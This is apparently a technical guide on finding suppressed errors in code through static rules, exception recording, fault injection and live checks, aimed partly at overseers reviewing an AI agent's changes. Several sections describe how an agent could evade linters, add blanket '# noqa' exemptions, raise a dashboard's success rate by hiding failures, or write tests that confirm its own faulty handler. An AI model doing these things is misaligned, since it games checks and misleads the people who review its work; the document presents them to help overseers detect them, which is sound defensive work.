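Yuan and colleagues based Aspirator on simple mistakes behind some of the outages they had studied. It examines Java bytecode, the compiled form of a program, one instruction at a time. If an instruction can throw an exception, Aspirator records which handler would catch it. It can then list the exceptions that might reach each handler and the instructions that throw them.

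Aspirator then applies three rules. It issues a warning if:

1. the handler is empty or only prints a log line;
2. the handler's source code contains a "TODO" or "FIXME" comment;
3. the handler catches a general category of exception, several specific kinds could reach it, and it stops the program.

The third rule depends on the recorded connections because `Throwable` in the HDFS datanode's handler doesn't show which exceptions the code inside the `try` block can throw.

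Some empty handlers are harmless because the program deals with the error immediately afterwards, as in this Java version of the price lookup:

```java
Integer price = null;
try {
    price = db.queryPrice(itemId);
} catch (SQLException e) { }
if (price == null) {
    throw new PriceUnavailable(itemId);
}
```

Aspirator gives no warning about an empty handler if the `try` block changes a variable and the code just after the handler checks that variable. It also gives none if the `try` block ends with `return`, `break` or `continue` and more code follows the handler. The program reaches that code only after an error, so Aspirator treats it as error handling.

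Users can add their own exemptions. For their tests, Yuan and colleagues exempted missing-file exceptions, because the vast majority didn't indicate a real error. They also exempted exceptions from methods that shut down, close or clean up, since the system is going down anyway. Neither exemption hid any of the trivial mistakes that caused the outages in their study.

The exemption for closing can still be risky. CodeQL's *Writable file handle closed without error handling*, a rule for Go, explains that an operating system may keep written data in memory until the program closes the file. A failed write may therefore cause no error until then, and a program that ignores the error may silently lose the data.

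The exemption for code after the handler has a gap too:

```java
try {
    return db.queryPrice(itemId);
} catch (SQLException e) { }
return 0;
```

Aspirator treats the last line as error handling, so it gives no warning about the shop's false price. Moving `return 0` into the handler wouldn't trigger a warning either, because the handler would then do more than print a log line.

### What an auditor would face

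Yuan and colleagues ran Aspirator on nine distributed systems or components of them. Each run took less than 15 seconds on a laptop. Most of the projects already ran FindBugs, the predecessor of SpotBugs, on every code submission. FindBugs had more than 400 rules, but Aspirator found new bugs in all nine.

The researchers called a warning a bug only if they could establish that the handler could lead to a failure. They called it a false positive if they clearly understood that the handler would not, and a bad practice if they couldn't tell without knowing the system better.

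| System | Handlers | Bugs | Bad practices | False positives | Share of warnings that were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cassandra | 4,365 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 69% |
| HDFS | 2,652 | 24 | 32 | 16 | 22% |
| CloudStack | 6,786 | 27 | 185 | 20 | 9% |
| All nine | 36,745 | 121 | 379 | 115 | 19% |

Aspirator gave 615 warnings in total, or one for every 60 handlers. About a fifth were definite bugs and about a fifth were false alarms. The remaining three-fifths would take most of an auditor's time, because judging them requires knowing the system.

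The share of warnings that are false is probably higher than 19%. The researchers sent developers 87 of the warnings they had first classed as bad practices. The developers fixed or confirmed 58 and rejected 17, which the researchers then counted as false positives. If developers had rejected the remaining bad practices at the same rate, about 30% of all warnings would have been false. The rate also varies with the quality of the code. Cassandra's developers had been careful and left little for Aspirator to find, so it gave few warnings on that code, and most of them were false.

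Some of the bugs were serious. When HBase failed to release a lock on a table, a handler logged a message and carried on, which could leave every server that needed the table waiting forever. In HDFS, the code that recovers users' data by replaying saved updates had an empty error handler, so an error there could lose data silently. Of the 171 bugs and bad practices that the team reported, developers fixed 73, confirmed another 70, rejected 17 and had not answered the other 11. One developer objected, "I fail to see the reason to handle every exception".

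Most of the false positives arose because Aspirator examines each function separately. Its exemption for a variable that is set and later checked doesn't apply if the check is in another function.

Aspirator would also have caught the mistakes behind 33% of the catastrophic failures in the four Java systems that Yuan and colleagues studied. This is weaker evidence, because they derived its rules from those same failures.

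### Following an error code from function to function

Aspirator needs a language with exceptions. C has none, so C functions usually return error codes, which the caller can lose in several ways:

```c
write_block(a);         /* unsaved: the code is never stored */

err = write_block(a);
err = write_block(b);   /* overwritten: the first code is gone */

err = write_block(a);
return 0;               /* unchecked: no statement looks at err */
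```

*EIO* (Gunawi, Rubio-González and colleagues, 2008) looked for such losses in Linux's file systems and storage drivers. Its tool first found the functions that generate any of 34 common error codes. It then followed each code from caller to caller until it reached a function that didn't pass it on, and examined whether that function checked it. Any `if` statement that tested the code counted as a check, so the tool would miss errors that the program tests for and then ignores. Aspirator's first rule looks for errors of this kind in Java.

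Of the 9,022 function calls that could return an error code, 1,153 (13%) didn't save it. This count excludes 39 false positives that the researchers removed by hand. Only five more codes were saved but never checked. The true number of lost codes could be higher, because the tool couldn't resolve about a fifth of the calls in which the program chooses the function while running. Analyzing all the file systems, about 372,000 lines of code, took 47 seconds on a Pentium 4 computer.

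Gunawi and colleagues don't claim that every lost error code does damage. Codes were lost much more often in operations that write data (19.6%) than in those that read it (4.3%). In the server for NFS, a system for sharing files over a network, a function meant to ensure that data had reached the disk called three operations and saved none of their error codes. The researchers made disk writes fail and confirmed that the user's computer was not notified.

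Comparing calls to the same function can help an auditor decide what to examine first. Only one of 33 calls to a function that sets up disk controllers ignored its error code, which looks like a mistake. But 53 of 54 calls to a function that removes a file system from Linux's list ignored the error code. That error may not matter, or many programmers may have made the same mistake. About 871 of the 1,153 lost codes came from functions whose codes most callers ignored. Gunawi and colleagues suspect that developers often ignored an error because the file system had no way to recover from it, in which case adding a check wouldn't help much.

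*Error Propagation Analysis for File Systems* (Rubio González, Gunawi and colleagues, 2009) extended the approach to error codes that a program overwrites, which their 2008 tool didn't report, and to codes whose variable disappears when a function ends. They applied it to four widely used Linux file systems.

Tønnesen (2025), in *Static analysis of return code propagation*, revived the idea for the Linux kernel after finding three related bugs in one network driver. In one, a function could report a request as invalid or unsupported, but its caller turned both into "invalid". The caller still reported an error, but gave the wrong reason for unsupported requests. Most of the bugs dated from 2018. One of them only began to matter when a later change added the "unsupported" code to the called function. An auditor who read only the changed lines would have seen a correct error code, because the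 mistake was in an older function that the change didn't touch.

### What current tools flag

Most projects can use existing linters instead of building their own tools. For Python, Pylint's `broad-exception-caught` (W0718) check flags `except Exception` because it can hide unrelated bugs. In Pylint's example, a program tries to load an optional module, and catching only `ImportError` allows for a missing module without hiding other problems.

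Ruff, another Python linter, has a similar rule, Astral's *blind-except (BLE001)*, but exempts handlers that raise the exception again or log its traceback. The original `get_price` triggers the rule because its log warning has no traceback. Adding `exc_info=True` to the log call includes the traceback and removes the linter's warning, but the checkout still receives 0. The exemption at first covered only the more serious log levels, until Ruff's *Allow more logging methods (BLE001)* extended it to every level, including "debug". *Swallowed Exceptions*, part of an online catalogue of defects in AI-written code, points out that debug messages are invisible in most live systems. A handler that logs the traceback at that level can therefore satisfy the rule without anyone seeing the error.

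Other Ruff rules concern the form of the code. Astral's *try-except-pass (S110)* flags handlers that contain only `pass`, Python's instruction to do nothing, and recommends logging the exception. Astral's *suppressible-exception (SIM105)* instead recommends replacing such a handler with `contextlib.suppress`. This makes the programmer's intention clearer but still suppresses the error, and rules that look for `except` clauses no longer match the code. Astral's *bare-except (E722)* flags `except:` without a named exception and suggests `except Exception`, which BLE001 may then flag.

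An empty handler can also do harm when it catches only one specific exception. CodeQL, a code-analysis tool with rules for several languages, gives an example in *Empty except*. The program tries to give up its special privileges, ignores a `SecurityError`, and continues with those privileges.

SpotBugs has a rule that flags Java methods that might ignore an exception. JetBrains' *Catch block may ignore exception* inspection covers similar cases, but not if the exception variable is named `ignore` or `ignored`. A programmer or an agent can therefore remove the warning by renaming the variable.

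Go functions usually return an error alongside their result. The linter errcheck and JetBrains' *Unhandled error* flag calls that don't use the error, such as a bare `os.Remove("non-existing")`. CodeQL's *Missing error check* flags code that uses a returned pointer without first checking either the pointer or the error. In Rust, the compiler warns about an unused `Result`, a type that holds either a value or an error. But `unwrap_or(0)` uses the result and replaces any error with 0, so it produces no such warning.

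*AIRA* comes closer to checking for truthfulness. One check flags code that returns a success signal after a critical operation has failed, and another flags return values that don't distinguish absence from failure. If code fails both the first check and the one for swallowed exceptions, Parris suggests treating the two failures together as a sign of explicit concealment.

### Price lookups that pass the rules

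An agent could write the price lookup in several ways that return a false 0 without triggering most of these rules. The first catches only the expected exception:

```python
def get_price(db, item_id):
    try:
        return db.query_value("SELECT price FROM items WHERE id = ?", item_id)
    except ConnectionLost:
        return 0
```

The second reads from a dictionary of prices and supplies a default for missing items:

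```python
def get_price(prices, item_id):
    return prices.get(item_id, 0)
```

The third leaves the error handling to another function:

```python
def safely(action, *args, default):
    try:
        return action(*args)
    except Exception:
        log.exception("Action failed")
        return default

def get_price(db, item_id):
    query = "SELECT price FROM items WHERE id = ?"
    return safely(db.query_value, query, item_id, default=0)
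```

The fourth is a shell command that updates the prices every night:

```
python update_prices.py 2>/dev/null || true
```

According to the published rules, three common checks should give these results:

| Version | Pylint, broad handlers | Ruff, broad handlers | CodeQL, empty handlers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, which logs a warning and returns 0 | Flagged | Flagged | Not flagged |
| Original, with a traceback in the log | Flagged | Not flagged | Not flagged |
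| Handler for `ConnectionLost` only | Not flagged | Not flagged | Not flagged |
| Dictionary default | Not flagged | Not flagged | Not flagged |
| Handler in `safely` | Flagged in `safely`, not in `get_price` | Not flagged | Not flagged |
| Shell command | Not flagged | Not flagged | Not flagged |

The short program that looks for constants would find the narrow handler, but it would also flag a function that tests whether some text is a number by trying to convert it and returning `False` if that fails. *Swallowed Exceptions* lists this as a legitimate use, since "not a number" is the correct answer. The two handlers differ in what the returned value means to whoever receives it, and the syntax tree doesn't record that.

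The dictionary default involves no exception, because `get` returns the default for a missing item where `prices[item_id]` would raise one. The same expression is sensible in a program that counts words, where a missing word has occurred zero times, so banning defaults everywhere would create many false alarms. It would be more practical to list the values for which the standard forbids a default, such as prices, balances and permissions, and flag any default for those.

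To catch the third version, an overseer could list the project's functions that swallow errors and flag every new call to them. Without this list, a check of the agent's new lines would find only an ordinary function call if `safely` was already in the project.

The shell command discards its error messages, and `|| true` makes the exit status zero even if the command fails. If the update fails, the shop keeps charging yesterday's prices. Neither Python linters nor *AIRA*'s scanner examine shell scripts. A text search works fairly well because shell scripts discard errors in a few recognisable ways. The search should also cover the configuration files that contain build and deployment commands.

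### Checking an agent's changes

An agent told to make the linter's warnings go away can fix the code or tell the linter to ignore it. *Swallowed Exceptions* describes a project, pollypm, with 1,066 handlers of the form `except Exception: pass`, including 278 in one file. Almost all carried the comment `# noqa: BLE001`, which tells the linter Ruff not to report a broad handler on that line, so anyone judging the project by its BLE001 warnings would have thought it had almost none. It isn't clear whether an agent or the developer added the comments, and one extreme case doesn't show how common the practice is.

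An overseer can make this harder to miss with the following procedure:

1. Run the linter on each changed file as it was before and after the change, using the old settings both times. Report only the new warnings.
2. If a function can now return or raise a different error, check the code that calls it, even if that code hasn't changed.
3. Search the change for new exemptions and count each one as a finding. Include `# noqa`, `contextlib.suppress`, Java exception variables named `ignored`, and any edits to the linter's settings.
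4. Require a written reason for each exemption, and reject the exemption if the reason doesn't hold.
5. Compare the remaining new handlers, defaults and shell commands with the standard, whether or not a rule flagged them.

If an agent clears 12 warnings by adding 12 exemptions, the overseer should still have 12 findings to review. Some of the exemptions may be justified, but a person or a separate reviewer should decide which.

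A good reason for suppressing errors must show that continuing is safe after any error the handler might catch. *Swallowed Exceptions* describes an agent program that loads its long-term memory inside a broad, empty handler with the comment "Memory is optional". That comment justifies continuing if the user never set up a memory, but not staying silent when a damaged file or a programming mistake prevents an existing memory from loading. A useful test is whether the reason would still hold if a typo in the code caused the error.

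The shop's product photos could pass this test:

```python
except Exception as err:  # noqa: BLE001 - page works without a photo; failures counted
    count_failure("product photo", err)
    return None
```

This reason holds even if a typing error is to blame.

An exemption should also cover as little as possible. *CodeCureAgent* (2025) describes an agent that fixes warnings from the code checker SonarQube or silences those it judges false. Its designers told it to prefer `//NOSONAR`, which applies to one line, over an annotation that can cover a whole class and hide warnings about code added later. However, `//NOSONAR` turns off every rule on its line, whereas a comment such as `# noqa: BLE001` turns off only one.

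*AIRA* returns "unknown" when its scanner can't reliably decide. For critical code, Parris recommends treating an "unknown" as a failure until a person has checked it. The same policy is sensible for the fifth step.

Rules work best against mistakes somebody has already seen. In Wu's assistant, tests and automatic checks failed to prevent new kinds of incident, but they blocked 87% of them from happening again. Whenever a swallowed error gets past the rules, the overseer should try to write a rule that would have caught it. For example, after a default price causes the shop to give away a basket of goods, the shop might add a rule that forbids any default for a price.

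## Finding suppressed errors by running the code

A runtime check can catch a suppressed error regardless of which code hid it. If the database fails and the checkout still receives a price of 0, the program has suppressed the error, whether the 0 came from a handler, a dictionary default or a function in another file. The check only works if the code runs and something goes wrong while it does. An overseer can record errors as they happen, cause them on purpose, or watch the live system for results that can't be right.

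### Recording exceptions

Python 3.12 added *sys.monitoring*, which lets monitoring tools register a callback, a function that runs whenever a chosen kind of event occurs. Four of the events track what happens to an exception.

| Event | When it occurs |
|---|---|
| `RAISE` | Code raises an exception |
| `EXCEPTION_HANDLED` | A handler receives it |
| `RERAISE` | Code raises the same exception again |
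| `PY_UNWIND` | The exception leaves a function |

The callback receives the exception, the function and the position in the code. This short recorder counts the exceptions that reach a handler:

```python
import sys
from collections import Counter

mon = sys.monitoring
handled = Counter()

def on_handled(code, position, exception):
    handled[code.co_filename, code.co_name, type(exception).__name__] += 1

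mon.use_tool_id(3, "exception recorder")
mon.register_callback(3, mon.events.EXCEPTION_HANDLED, on_handled)
mon.set_events(3, mon.events.EXCEPTION_HANDLED)
```

If the connection drops during a price lookup, the recorder counts a lost connection in `get_price`, whether the function then returns 0 or raises `PriceUnavailable`. To distinguish the two, the recorder could also record `PY_RETURN` events, which give a function's return value. It could then report that `get_price` handled a lost connection and then returned 0. A tool can limit `PY_RETURN` to selected functions, such as those that return prices or balances.

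Handling an exception doesn't always suppress an error. The version of `get_price` that retries also handles lost connections, and it often then returns the real price. The record therefore gives an overseer a list of handlers to compare with the standard, and how often each one ran. It omits errors that never raise a Python exception, such as a missing item that a dictionary default replaces with 0.

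*PEP 669* (Shannon, 2021), which proposed this feature, notes that Python's older debuggers and profilers commonly slowed programs by a factor of about ten. Turning on exception events adds little overhead because Python checks for them only when an exception occurs. Each callback still takes time, which adds up in a program that raises thousands of harmless exceptions a second. In Python 3.14, a tool can't turn these events off for just the part of the program that raises most of them. Python 3.15 lets a tool turn them off for a whole function, but the recorder would then miss any serious exception there.

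Java's built-in Flight Recorder records an event when a program creates an exception object, according to OpenJDK, the project that develops Java. The event shows where the exception came from, but not which handler caught it or what the handler did. An auditor has to work that out from the source code.

Since JDK 25, JDK Flight Recorder has recorded thrown exceptions by default, up to 100 a second. In *RFR*, a message reviewing the change, Gahlin (2025) estimates that recording where each exception came from takes about 5,000 nanoseconds, so 100 would take half a millisecond, or 0.05% of one second of processor time. Before this change, the whole recorder used less than 1% of processor time with its default settings, according to *Programmer’s Guide to the JDK Flight Recorder* (Nordström, 2023).

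The limit keeps overhead low but can hide rare errors. Suppose a program creates 10,000 harmless exceptions in a second and one for a lost connection. If the recorder samples 100 of them evenly, it has about a 1% chance of recording the lost connection.

### Injecting errors from the top down

An ordinary test run may produce hardly any errors to record. Stoica, Sethi and colleagues (2024), in *If At First You Don't Succeed, Try, Try, Again...?*, ran the tests of eight large Java applications. Close to 10% of the tests called code that could retry a failed operation, but retries almost never happened because the temporary errors that trigger them are rare in testing. Fault injection deliberately causes such errors to see how the program responds.

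Most injection tools work from the top down. They start the system, give it work, and make operations fail as it runs. *LFI* describes a tool that injects failures when a program calls a shared library, a collection of code that many programs use. The tool first analyses the library's compiled code to learn which errors each function can return. A later version found 11 serious new bugs in programs including Git and MySQL, without access to their source code.

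*FATE and DESTINI*, by Gunawi, Do and colleagues, presents two tools for systems that run across many machines. FATE intercepts disk and network operations and can make each one fail in several ways, such as by crashing the machine, corrupting the data or cutting the network. It records the combinations of failures it has tried and repeats the task until it has no new ones to try.

The number of combinations grows quickly. Testing how HDFS adds data to a file took 1,199 runs and more than two hours, even though the researchers allowed only crashes during disk operations and two crashes per run. Three bugs caused all 116 failed runs. The researchers then grouped failures that triggered the same recovery steps and tested one from each group, so they could explore distinct kinds of recovery about ten times faster.

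Gunawi and colleagues say that tests need a statement of what should happen as well as injected failures. Without one, a test can automatically detect only the failures that interrupt it, so it would miss a price of 0. DESTINI lets developers state the expected behaviour in short logical rules, typically about five lines each. With 74 of these rules, the team found 16 new bugs and reproduced 51 old ones.

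One DESTINI rule checked that HDFS kept copies of data on more than one rack of machines, so that the data would survive the loss of a rack. If the connection between racks fails during a write, all the copies may end up on one rack, which is acceptable temporarily. A background process should have corrected this later, but it checked only the number of copies, not their location, so it never moved any. Users could still read the data, and nothing crashed. DESTINI exposed the problem by checking the locations once recovery should have finished. Checking earlier would have caused a false alarm.

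### Working back from the handler

Yuan and colleagues recommend a bottom-up approach, in which the tester picks a handler and works out how to make it run. In their example, an HBase handler shut down the whole cluster after a rare exception. The exception occurred only if one server opened a region and died at the wrong moment, and another server then opened the same region. A top-down tool would have to produce this sequence by chance, but a tester who starts from the handler can make the call inside the `try` block throw the exception directly.

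Such tests can often be small. A unit test could reproduce 77% of the failures in the study, and 98% of the failures needed no more than three machines. Testers can also trigger events that normally take a long time to occur. For example, a test can force HBase to split a region immediately instead of waiting for the region to grow.

The evidence for the bottom-up approach partly reflects how the researchers chose which failures to study. Hadoop's developers already used their own top-down injection tool, so any bugs it caught were fixed before users could report them. The sample therefore shows what such tools miss but can't be used to estimate how much they find. Yuan and colleagues also proposed the bottom-up approach but didn't build a tool to automate it.

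For the shop, a bottom-up test needs a false database that always fails:

```python
class BrokenDatabase:
    def query_value(self, query, item_id):
        raise ConnectionLost("injected")

def test_lost_connection_is_reported():
    with pytest.raises(PriceUnavailable):
        get_price(BrokenDatabase(), {}, "A17")
```

The empty braces stand for a cache with no saved prices. The test passes only if `get_price` raises `PriceUnavailable`, so a version that returns 0 fails no matter how the programmer wrote the handler. A second test should raise the database's error for a misspelled table name and confirm that the error reaches the checkout unchanged.

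### Reusing ordinary tests

Most projects lack tests like these but have many ordinary ones. Stoica and colleagues built WASABI, a tool that reuses those ordinary tests to check retry code. It runs all the tests once to see which ones reach an operation that the program would retry. Then it reruns selected tests and throws an exception just before the operation, either once or up to 100 times. A single exception shows whether the program recovers properly, and a long series shows whether it pauses between attempts and eventually gives up.

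The tests produced 63 reports across the eight applications, and the researchers judged 42 of them real bugs. In 20 cases the program could retry forever, in 17 it didn't pause between attempts, and in five it failed in some other way while retrying. In HDFS, for example, one network exception could crash the program because the handler tried to log details of an object that didn't exist yet. Testing took about 10 hours for most applications.

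WASABI reached only 135 (42%) of the 323 pieces of retry code that the researchers had identified. No existing test called some of the rest, and others responded to error codes, while WASABI injects only exceptions. About 10% of the tests that reached retry code had lowered the maximum number of attempts to two or fewer, so WASABI had to restore the normal setting. A separate search of the source code found 87 bugs, including 20 that the tests had also found.

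If a test crashes with the same exception that WASABI injected, the tool ignores the crash, because passing the error on is usually correct. About 90% of the crashes were of this kind. But WASABI has no specific check for an injected error that disappears. If `get_price` swallowed the exception and returned 0, the tool would probably detect this only if the original test later checked the price.

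The researchers used GPT-4 to find retry code, because programmers write it in so many ways. GPT-4 found 84 pieces of retry code that weren't loops, which the conventional search couldn't detect, but it missed about 100 loops, all in large files. Running it cost about $8 per application. Today's much more capable models would probably miss fewer loops.

A model could also write the missing tests by starting from each handler and working out which operation has to fail to trigger it. This would automate the approach Yuan and colleagues proposed. Before relying on such a test, an overseer should replace the handler's contents with `return 0` and confirm that the test fails.

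### Accounting for every injected error

To find errors that disappear, an overseer can account for each injected error much as a bookkeeper accounts for each payment. The program should either repair the error or report it to someone who can act. Any error left over is lost:

injected errors = repaired + reported + lost

In a hypothetical example, a tester makes a copy of the shop in which every item has a known price above zero, then runs 1,000 price lookups and injects a database error into 50 of them.

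| Outcome | Lookups | What the checkout received |
|---|---|---|
| No error injected | 950 | The right price |
| Error repaired by a retry | 30 | The right price |
| Error reported | 5 | `PriceUnavailable` |
| Error lost | 15 | A price of 0, which it stored |

The balance is 50 = 30 + 5 + 15, so the program lost 30% of the injected errors. A typical dashboard would show a success rate of 99.5%, because 995 of the 1,000 lookups returned a number, although only 980 returned the right price. If an agent then changed the code to return 0 in the five reported cases too, the dashboard's success rate would rise to 100%, but the program would still return only 980 right prices and would now lose 20 errors instead of 15.

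The tester should classify each lookup by what the checkout received, not by what the program wrote in its log. A lookup counts once even if several attempts fail. If the checkout receives a saved price marked with its age, the error counts as reported if the checkout acts on the age. Some reports arrive late, such as a daily count of missing photos, so the tester has to wait for them before counting an error as lost.

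The variety of errors matters more than their number. Fifty dropped connections may all run the same handler, while a mixture of dropped connections, timeouts, rejected passwords and misspelled table names can show which kinds of error the program loses. In the illustration, the 15 lost errors might all be timeouts. A program that loses none of 50 randomly chosen errors could still be losing up to about 6% of such errors, at 95% confidence.

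### Watching a live system

A test copy won't reproduce everything that can go wrong in use. In a gray failure, users have problems while the system's monitors report that it is healthy. Wu credits the term to a 2017 paper by Huang and colleagues, who explained the problem as a difference between what happens to the application and what the monitor can observe.

A basic health check is especially likely to miss suppressed errors. It requests a special page every few seconds and sends an alert if the program doesn't return "ok". The page can still return "ok" when a suppressed error has set every price to 0, because loading it doesn't require looking up a price.

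A better check performs the real operation. The shop could keep a test item priced at 17.43, add it to a basket once a minute, and compare the total with that price. The price is unusual so that a default value is unlikely to match it. The check should use the same servers, network and permissions as a customer's order, but stop before charging a card.

Such a check detects a total failure quickly, but it may take hours to detect an occasional one. If 1.5% of lookups return 0 at random, as in the illustration, 60 checks have about a 60% chance of catching at least one false 0. A 95% chance requires about 200 checks, which take more than three hours at one a minute.

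The shop can also check real orders for results that should be impossible. This check needs separate information, such as a list of the items that are supposed to be free. Comparing each total with the sum of its prices won't help, because an order in which every price is zero still adds up correctly.

In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) developed checks of this kind for APIs, the interfaces through which programs request data from other services. They tried plausible mistakes on 15 public research APIs, and 11 of the APIs failed silently at least once. Ten ignored a misnamed filter and returned the unfiltered count with a success code. The largest of these counts was 691 times too high.

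One check relies on arithmetic. Suppose a catalogue lists 120 red items, and a program requests from an API the number of red items in stock. The API ignores the stock condition and returns 120. The check then requests the number of red items that are not in stock, and gets 120 again. The two counts should add up to 120 but add up to 240, so the API can't have applied the filter correctly. The check can't detect an error that leaves the sum unchanged, such as counts of 50 and 70 when the true ones are 60 and 60.

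Detecting a bad result doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it. In tests with seven open language models, agents without a guard gave wrong answers in 74.0% of the runs where the researchers had injected a silent fault. Warning the agents that the check had failed reduced this only to 70.1%, because they mostly reported the suspect count anyway. When the harness withheld the count, wrong answers fell to 1.7%. The agents then mostly answered that they couldn't determine the answer, and seldom found the right one. This is a reason for the shop to block an order with an impossible price instead of only logging a warning.

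### Breaking the system to test the monitor

A monitor is itself a program and can fail silently. Wu's personal assistant had 827 automatic checks on its code and configuration. The program that ran them looked for each check's code in one field of a settings file, but 67 checks stored their code in a field with a different name. For those 67, the program ran empty code, which raises no exception, so they passed for months without checking anything.

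Wu found the problem because he tests each new check by deliberately breaking what it is supposed to protect. One new check still passed, which led him to the other empty ones. He would otherwise have had no reason to doubt them, since a check that does nothing gives the same result as one that finds nothing wrong. Similarly, some of his diagnostic tools returned empty output when the operating system denied them access, and the assistant recorded this as normal.

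The owner of the shop could test its monitor like this:

1. On a test copy connected to the real monitor, make `get_price` return 0 whenever the connection drops, and then drop the connection.
2. Confirm that an alert reaches the right person within the time that the standard allows.
3. Restore the code and the connection, and confirm that the alert clears.
4. Switch off the monitor and confirm that a separate system reports its absence.
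5. Repeat the test after every change to the monitor.

The monitor should also report how many checks ran and how much each one examined. Reporting "760 checks ran and 67 contained no code" instead of "827 checks passed" would have exposed the problem on the first day.

Wu later tried 16 kinds of sabotage on his system, ten based on past incidents and six on suspected blind spots. His checks missed some at first but caught all 16 after he added more. Because he wrote the new checks in response to those misses, the perfect score is weak evidence that his system would catch faults he hasn't thought of.

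### What a test run can miss

Running the code can't show whether a handler would suppress errors if that handler never runs. This is a particular problem with agents' code, because tests don't run most of the exception-handling lines that agents add. An overseer should therefore list all the handlers with a static check, compare that list with the handlers that ran, and treat the rest as untested.

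Yuan and colleagues found that 38% of the failures they studied occurred only in systems that had been running for a long time. About a quarter didn't always occur even when the tester supplied the right events in the right order, usually because they also depended on exact timing. A single clean run is weak evidence against failures like these. Repeating the run with different delays helps, as does leaving a test copy running for days while injecting occasional errors.

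Tests written by the agent under review are weak evidence too, because the agent may have built the same mistake into the code and the test. Consider this one:

```python
def test_get_price_handles_errors():
    assert get_price(BrokenDatabase(), {}, "A17") == 0
```

Suppose an agent writes a handler that gives an item away when an error occurs, and then writes a test for it. The test injects an error, runs the handler and passes because it expects the item to be given away. It would improve the project's coverage figures, and its name might suggest that the agent has dealt with errors carefully, but it would fail if somebody corrected the handler. The overseer should instead take the expected results from the standard the program is supposed to meet, and choose the injected errors without telling the agent which ones to expect.

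## What static and runtime checks each catch, miss and cost

Static checks can inspect error handlers that no test has run, while runtime checks can detect a wrong price even when the code that produced it looks harmless. Few overseers can run every check of both kinds, so they need to know how much each would add. The outages that Yuan and colleagues traced give a first estimate, because the kind of mistake in a handler largely determines which method could have found it.

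### The 48 catastrophic failures, by method

| Simplest method that could have found the mistake | Failures | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| A simple rule applied to the code | About 17 | 17 |
| Any test that ran the handler | About 11 more | 28 |
| Neither, because the bug was complex | About 16 | 44 |
| Neither, because error handling was not to blame | 4 | 48 |

The 17 is an upper limit because it includes every mistake simple enough for a rule to describe. A real tool also has to support the language and recognise the code. Aspirator, for example, works only on Java and compatible languages, and would have caught the mistakes behind about 13 of the failures.

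Yuan and colleagues' estimate also depends on developers fixing what Aspirator found. By the time they published, developers had fixed only about 43% of what the team had reported. At that rate, 17 warnings would have prevented about seven outages. Developers would presumably hurry to fix a mistake if they knew it could bring down a whole cluster, but Aspirator doesn't estimate how serious each warning is.

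The 28 is also an upper limit, because a test can run a handler without detecting that it swallows an error. The HBase handler only logged "split failed", so a test of it would have passed unless the test also checked for the missing data.

To find the 16 complex bugs, someone would have had to imagine an unusual situation, such as the HDFS client with faulty memory, though injecting errors at random might expose a few.

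### Six versions of the price lookup

The outage figures reveal little about wrong values that nobody notices, so it helps to compare the methods on the shop's price lookup as well. Five of the versions below have appeared before in some form. The sixth retries forever:

```python
def get_price(db, item_id):
    while True:
        try:
            return db.query_value("SELECT price FROM items WHERE id = ?", item_id)
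        except ConnectionLost:
            time.sleep(1)
```

This version never gives the checkout a false price. If the database stays down, however, the checkout waits indefinitely and never learns why.

In the table, a pattern rule is a common linter rule for empty or broad handlers. The results in the recording column apply to a run in which the lookup really fails, and those in the injection column apply when the tester compares what the checkout receives with the shop's standard.

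| Version | Pattern rule | Cross-function tracing | Exception recording | Fault injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty handler that leaves the price at 0 | Yes, from its shape | Yes, the exception goes no further | Yes, and it shows which function handled the exception | Yes, the checkout gets 0 |
| Broad handler that logs a warning and returns 0 | Usually, because it is broad | Yes, if the tool doesn't count a log line as a report | Yes, but only the return value shows that the handler is a bad one | Yes, the checkout gets 0 |
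| Handler for `ConnectionLost` that returns 0 | No, it is neither empty nor broad | Yes, the exception goes no further | Yes, again with the return value | Yes, if the tester injects that exception |
| Dictionary default of 0 | No, there is no handler | No, there is no error to follow | No, Python raises no exception | Yes, if the tester removes an item's price |
| Shell command that discards the error | Only with a text search of shell commands | Rarely, because the tool would have to follow the error from Python into the shell | Partly: it can show an exception leaving the script, but not what the shell did next | Yes, if the tester checks whether the prices changed or anyone got an alert |
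| Endless retry | No, unless somebody writes a rule for such loops | Partly: the tool must also work out whether the loop can end | Yes, as the same exception again and again | Yes, if the failure lasts |

Fault injection can find all six, but only if the tester chooses the right failure and knows what should happen. Dropping the database connection wouldn't expose the dictionary default, because the program has already loaded its prices into memory. A single dropped connection wouldn't expose the endless retry either, since the second attempt would succeed.

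The other three methods all miss the dictionary default, so an overseer who relies on them also needs the rule against default prices.

### What a finding costs and what it proves

| Method | Set-up | Must the faulty code run? | What a finding proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern rule | Switch on an existing linter | No | The code has a suspicious shape |
| Cross-function tracing | Find or build a tool that can map the program's calls | No | An error could get lost on some route, though the program may never take it |
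| Exception recording | Add a few lines of code and run the program while errors occur | Yes | The error happened, and a particular handler received it |
| Fault injection | Arrange the failure, reach the code and define the right result | Yes | The program responds wrongly to this error |

None of these findings shows how often the error occurs in real use; measuring that requires a check on the live system. A clean result shows even less, because a linter looks only for the patterns on its list and an injection run tests only the errors injected and the code it reaches.

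The study of retry code by Stoica and colleagues comes closest to comparing the methods directly. They injected exceptions during existing tests and had GPT-4 read the source code one file at a time, looking for retries with no limit or no pause. They also used CodeQL to compare how each program treated the same exception in different places. For example, one exception led to a retry in 17 of the 20 places that might have retried, so the other three looked suspicious.

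| Method | Reports | Real bugs | Reports per real bug | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aspirator's rules, nine systems | 615 | 121 | 5.1 | Under 15 seconds a system |
| Injected exceptions, eight applications | 63 | 42 | 1.5 | About 10 hours for most applications |
| GPT-4 reading the code, same eight | 139 | 79 | 1.8 | About $8 an application |
| CodeQL comparing retries, same eight | 9 | 8 | 1.1 | Not reported separately |

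Aspirator looked for different mistakes in different systems, and its count of 121 real problems leaves out 379 warnings that its makers could neither confirm nor rule out. If all of those were real, there would be 1.2 warnings per real problem instead of 5.1. Either way, the main burden is the time people spend reviewing the reports. If each takes ten minutes to judge, Aspirator's 615 warnings would take about 100 hours and the 63 injection reports about ten.

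GPT-4 and the injected exceptions both looked for missing limits and pauses. Injection found 37 such bugs and GPT-4 found 79, with 20 in common. Ecologists use this kind of overlap to estimate animal populations. If each method's chance of finding a bug didn't depend on whether the other had found it, the total would be about

37 × 79 / 20 ≈ 146

Together the two methods found 96 bugs, so about 50 would remain. The real number remaining is probably higher if some bugs are easy for both methods to find, because that inflates the overlap.

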